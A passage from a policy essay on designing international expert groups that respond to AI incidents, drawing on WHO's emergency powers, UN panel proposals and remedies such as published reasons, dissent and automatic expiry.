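WHO's Emergency Committee also grew out of a crisis. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, WHO advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, and later extended its warnings to ten areas in all, including some in Canada. It had no mandate from its member states to do this, and China objected fiercely. But the disease stopped spreading between people within months, and most governments saw the response as a success. In 2005 they wrote the new powers into the International Health Regulations and created the committee.

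The best-known model for a rapid-response group therefore came from emergency authority that became permanent. Permanence was not a bad outcome here, since WHO previously could not even publish news of an outbreak without the affected state's approval. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that exceptional measures can be legitimate if they are a last resort and their benefits outweigh the loss of representation, but that permanent powers need some democratic authorisation of their own. WHO at least obtained its members' formal approval afterwards, whereas the Security Council repeated its exceptional measures.

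States sometimes take emergency powers back from international organisations. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations summary of Kreuder-Sonnen's book, explains that whether this happens depends on whether the organisation or its critics can argue more credibly about proportionality. An organisation can defend its powers most easily while people still feel threatened and can see that the measures work. Its critics do better once the fear has faded, especially if the measures violate rights that almost everyone accepts.

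The Security Council's blacklists of terrorism suspects fit this explanation. The people listed faced severe sanctions but had no court to appeal to. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European measures implementing the sanctions, and over the following years the Council accepted several limits on the blacklists. The most powerful states had wanted to keep both the blacklists and the Council's power to legislate, so their influence alone cannot explain why only the blacklists changed. WHO also lost some of its authority after the dispute over the 2009 influenza pandemic.

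Kreuder-Sonnen describes permanence as a tendency, but a handful of selected cases cannot show how strong that tendency is. The explanation for reversals is also hard to test, because the clearest evidence that an argument was credible is that its supporters won.

An advisory group cannot freeze bank accounts or legislate for 193 states, so most of the danger of emergency powers does not apply to it. But WHO's travel warnings were also only advice, and Kreuder-Sonnen still counts them as an emergency power because they interfered in matters that had belonged to the states concerned. The risk for an AI group would grow if a law or contract attached automatic consequences to its findings, for example by requiring companies to suspend a model that the group called dangerous. Procedural shortcuts can also become habits, and a group that skips outside review once because time is short may skip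 it more readily the next time.

The United States opposes the UN AI panel, so the panel lacks the main force that would make its powers permanent. It is more likely to lose its power to issue urgent briefs than to gain more authority through it. An arrangement among allies is different because the powerful governments would hold the authority themselves. An agreement to share a dangerous model among their experts for a few weeks could become a lasting rule about which countries may examine such models. The "trusted partners" scheme under discussion in the G7 could develop this way.

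### Three ways to divide the work

Chatham House would put speed first. It would begin with countries that already trust one another, such as members of the G7, the EU or the "Five Eyes", an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. Their AI institutes would gain a formal role in crises and host the rapid-response teams. Some of these institutes already have agreements with leading developers, so their staff could begin testing a model while the UN AI panel was still waiting for documents.

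China and most developing countries would not be included at the start. Chatham House proposes a later audit of how well crisis prevention had worked, and suggests that either the institutes' network or the UN panel host it to make it more inclusive. Through the UN panel, experts from other countries could judge the response afterwards, but their governments would have had no say while it was under way.

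The case of Claude Mythos Preview supports Chatham House's argument about speed, because Britain's institute reported on the model within days of its announcement. But the American government later moved to block foreign access, which exposes a weakness in relying on trust between allies, since access continues only while the developer's home government allows it.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine expert independence with political support inside the UN. Their paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed three layers:

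- A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the annual report, and meet three times a year.
- A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report and meet monthly.
- Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 specialists, would meet every two weeks and produce regular reports, as well as ad hoc reports on urgent topics.

The ad hoc reports matter most after an incident. The chair of a working group would choose the topic, and the group would publish a preliminary draft as soon as its members agreed on it. The final version would follow consultation with the expert committee. States would not vote on these reports, but in the annual report a two-thirds majority of the council (27 of its 40 members) could change the experts' wording, and any member could add a dissenting footnote.

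This would keep politics out of the first draft while still giving governments a role. About 150 states would have no seat on the council at any one time, although the seats would rotate. Civil society and industry would have their own advisory councils, and each working group could include up to three experts with ties to either sector. The weak point is the annual report. A group might describe an incident bluntly in May, and 27 governments might then vote for a milder account in the report later that year, though readers could compare the two versions.

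Four months after the paper appeared, the General Assembly chose a simpler design, with 40 experts and no council of states. It also admitted company employees, whom Morse and colleagues would have kept off the main expert committee. The panel's first brief, published as an advance unedited version without government approval, was close to the preliminary draft they had proposed, but no group of governments has to discuss it. A council might have helped ensure that discussion, though it probably would not have gained the support of the United States.

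Pouget and colleagues would use two institutions. Governments and scientists would together write broad UN reports on AI's risks and benefits, over a cycle of several years. Independent scientists at another organisation would assess the risks of the most advanced systems at least once a year. Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts for the scientists:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
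| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental body | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

These ratings were offered as a starting point for further analysis, and the institutes have gained experience since 2024. But no host was rated strong in every area, and the one that seemed best protected from political disputes was also the least inclusive.

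With two institutions, the scientists could work quickly while the UN kept its broad participation. Depending on the host, many countries would have little influence over the scientific report and would wait years for the UN's. Neither report would be much use in the first month after an incident. The proposals also overlap more than they seem to, because Robert Trager worked on both this paper and the Oxford one.

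Two institutions now exist, but both rely on independent experts. The International AI Safety Report has continued, and the UN created a panel of scientists instead of the government-led process that Pouget and colleagues wanted. They had warned that a scientist-led UN panel could dilute the discussion of AI's risks without gaining the support that comes from involving governments. The panel's first brief dealt entirely with loss of control, which counts against the concern about dilution. The concern about support looks more accurate so far, because governments took no part in writing the brief and have no duty to respond to it.

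Pouget and colleagues recommended that the two efforts share some experts so that they could learn from each other, but warned against too much entanglement. Yoshua Bengio now has a leading role in both, so a government that comes to distrust him can dismiss both.

### Agreeing on rules and rosters beforehand

A standing body can do much of the slow, inclusive work before anything happens. Such preparation helped WHO assemble its influenza committee faster than ICAO could set up its MH17 task force. In a treaty-making example from Chatham House, governments had a full draft on phasing down HFCs, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration, years before they were politically ready to agree on it. Having the draft did not shorten that wait, but it allowed governments to adopt the Kigali Amendment relatively quickly in 2016, once they were ready.

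Agreeing on the procedure in advance also helps with legitimacy, because governments approve it before they know whom it will embarrass. A country that has accepted a 48-hour limit for its objections cannot easily call the limit unfair when one of its own companies is under review.

Preparing a procedure does not guarantee that officials will use it, as the Ebola delay showed. Preparation also works only if states agree in advance, which they declined to do for the UN's Emergency Platform. Even a well-designed procedure may not cover the first incident of a new kind. Chatham House therefore proposes fixing the purpose and scope of such agreements but making the rest modular, so that governments can choose the parts that suit the crisis.

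### A narrow first output, then a wide review

Evidence from Cash and colleagues supports consulting broadly before experts begin their analysis. The US National Assessment of Climate Change first brought regional groups together to decide what it should study, then gave the analysis to a more selective group of experts. A small group that publishes a limited finding within two weeks and opens it to broader review afterwards reverses this order, but it gives governments something to use at once without treating the first answer as final.

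The bird flu papers were already in print when WHO consulted more widely, which shows what can go wrong when wide consultation comes last. Even if a review then corrects a text, it can't undo decisions people have already based on it.

The remedy would work better if the broad consultation took place before any incident. Each year, a body could ask governments, companies and civil society groups what they would need to know in the first week after three or four kinds of incident. The group would then start with questions many people had helped choose. The later review would still be useful for finding the group's mistakes and omissions.

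### Published reasons and dissent

When an expert group publishes its reasons, outsiders can check whether it considered their concerns. Published arguments helped governments judge WHO's disputed mpox decision in 2022. In 2009, secrecy around WHO's influenza committee made people more suspicious of it.

A dissenting note can also show whose view the main text leaves out. Ireland's representative, for example, recorded a concern that the interim AI safety report was "excessively negative". Without the note, readers might have assumed that all 30 countries were comfortable with the report's tone.

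But openness also causes problems. Cash and colleagues observe that people who oppose an assessment's implications use uncertainty and disagreement to attack its credibility. A company could quote one dissenting expert and ignore the other 11. Schmidt points out that the European Commission's efforts to publish more had left people with masses of documents that few could sort through. A clear two-page summary of the evidence, the vote and the main objection would serve most readers better than 400 pages of minutes.

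Explaining a decision to countries is no substitute for giving them a role in it. A country that had no part in the work may understand why the group ignored its problem and still think that unfair. If the group relied on confidential logs, outsiders can check its reasoning but can't verify the evidence behind it.

### Automatic expiry

An expiry date addresses the worry about permanent powers more directly than the other remedies, because supporters of a power then need the votes to keep it, rather than opponents needing the votes to end it. Suppose a council of 40 states needs 27 votes to make any decision. If an emergency power has no end date, 14 states can keep it in force by blocking its repeal, but if it expires after three months, 14 states can end it by blocking an extension.

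WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months, which shows that expiry dates can work in a real emergency. Resolution 1373 had no end date and was still in force almost 18 years later, when Kreuder-Sonnen wrote about it. The two cases differ in too many ways to prove that the expiry date made the difference, but the voting rule is a good reason to expect one to help.

Even after a temporary measure expires, the precedent it set remains. WHO's warnings about SARS ended, but their example led to new permanent powers. Extensions can also become routine if the same official proposes them every three months and nobody objects. A body could reduce this risk by requiring a fresh reason for each extension, and a new group with different members after the second. A strict deadline can end a group just before a company's root-cause analysis arrives, so the standing body needs someone to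 receive evidence after the group disbands.

### Unequal information and absent powers

All four remedies leave the developer with most of the evidence. A fair procedure can ensure that a member from Kenya and a member from California receive the same documents, but the company still decides what goes into them. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, which would collect data from companies and remove or combine sensitive details before passing the data to scientists. Governments could encourage companies to provide accurate data by making some reporting compulsory and offering limited legal protection for what they disclose. This would give more experts access, but they would depend on the intermediary's choices as well as the company's.

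A major state's refusal to take part is harder to deal with. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, major powers will stay in international bodies only if they are compensated for lost influence, for example with special veto rights or senior posts. A veto would ruin an incident group, because the state most likely to use it would often be the home of the company under review. The body could offer less damaging privileges, such as letting that state nominate one expert, question the witnesses and attach a reply to the report. These would give the state a reason to attend without letting it stop the work.

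If the state still refuses, the group can finish its work with the evidence it has and publish a list of what it requested and did not receive. The gaps would remain, but readers would know what evidence was missing and who had withheld it.
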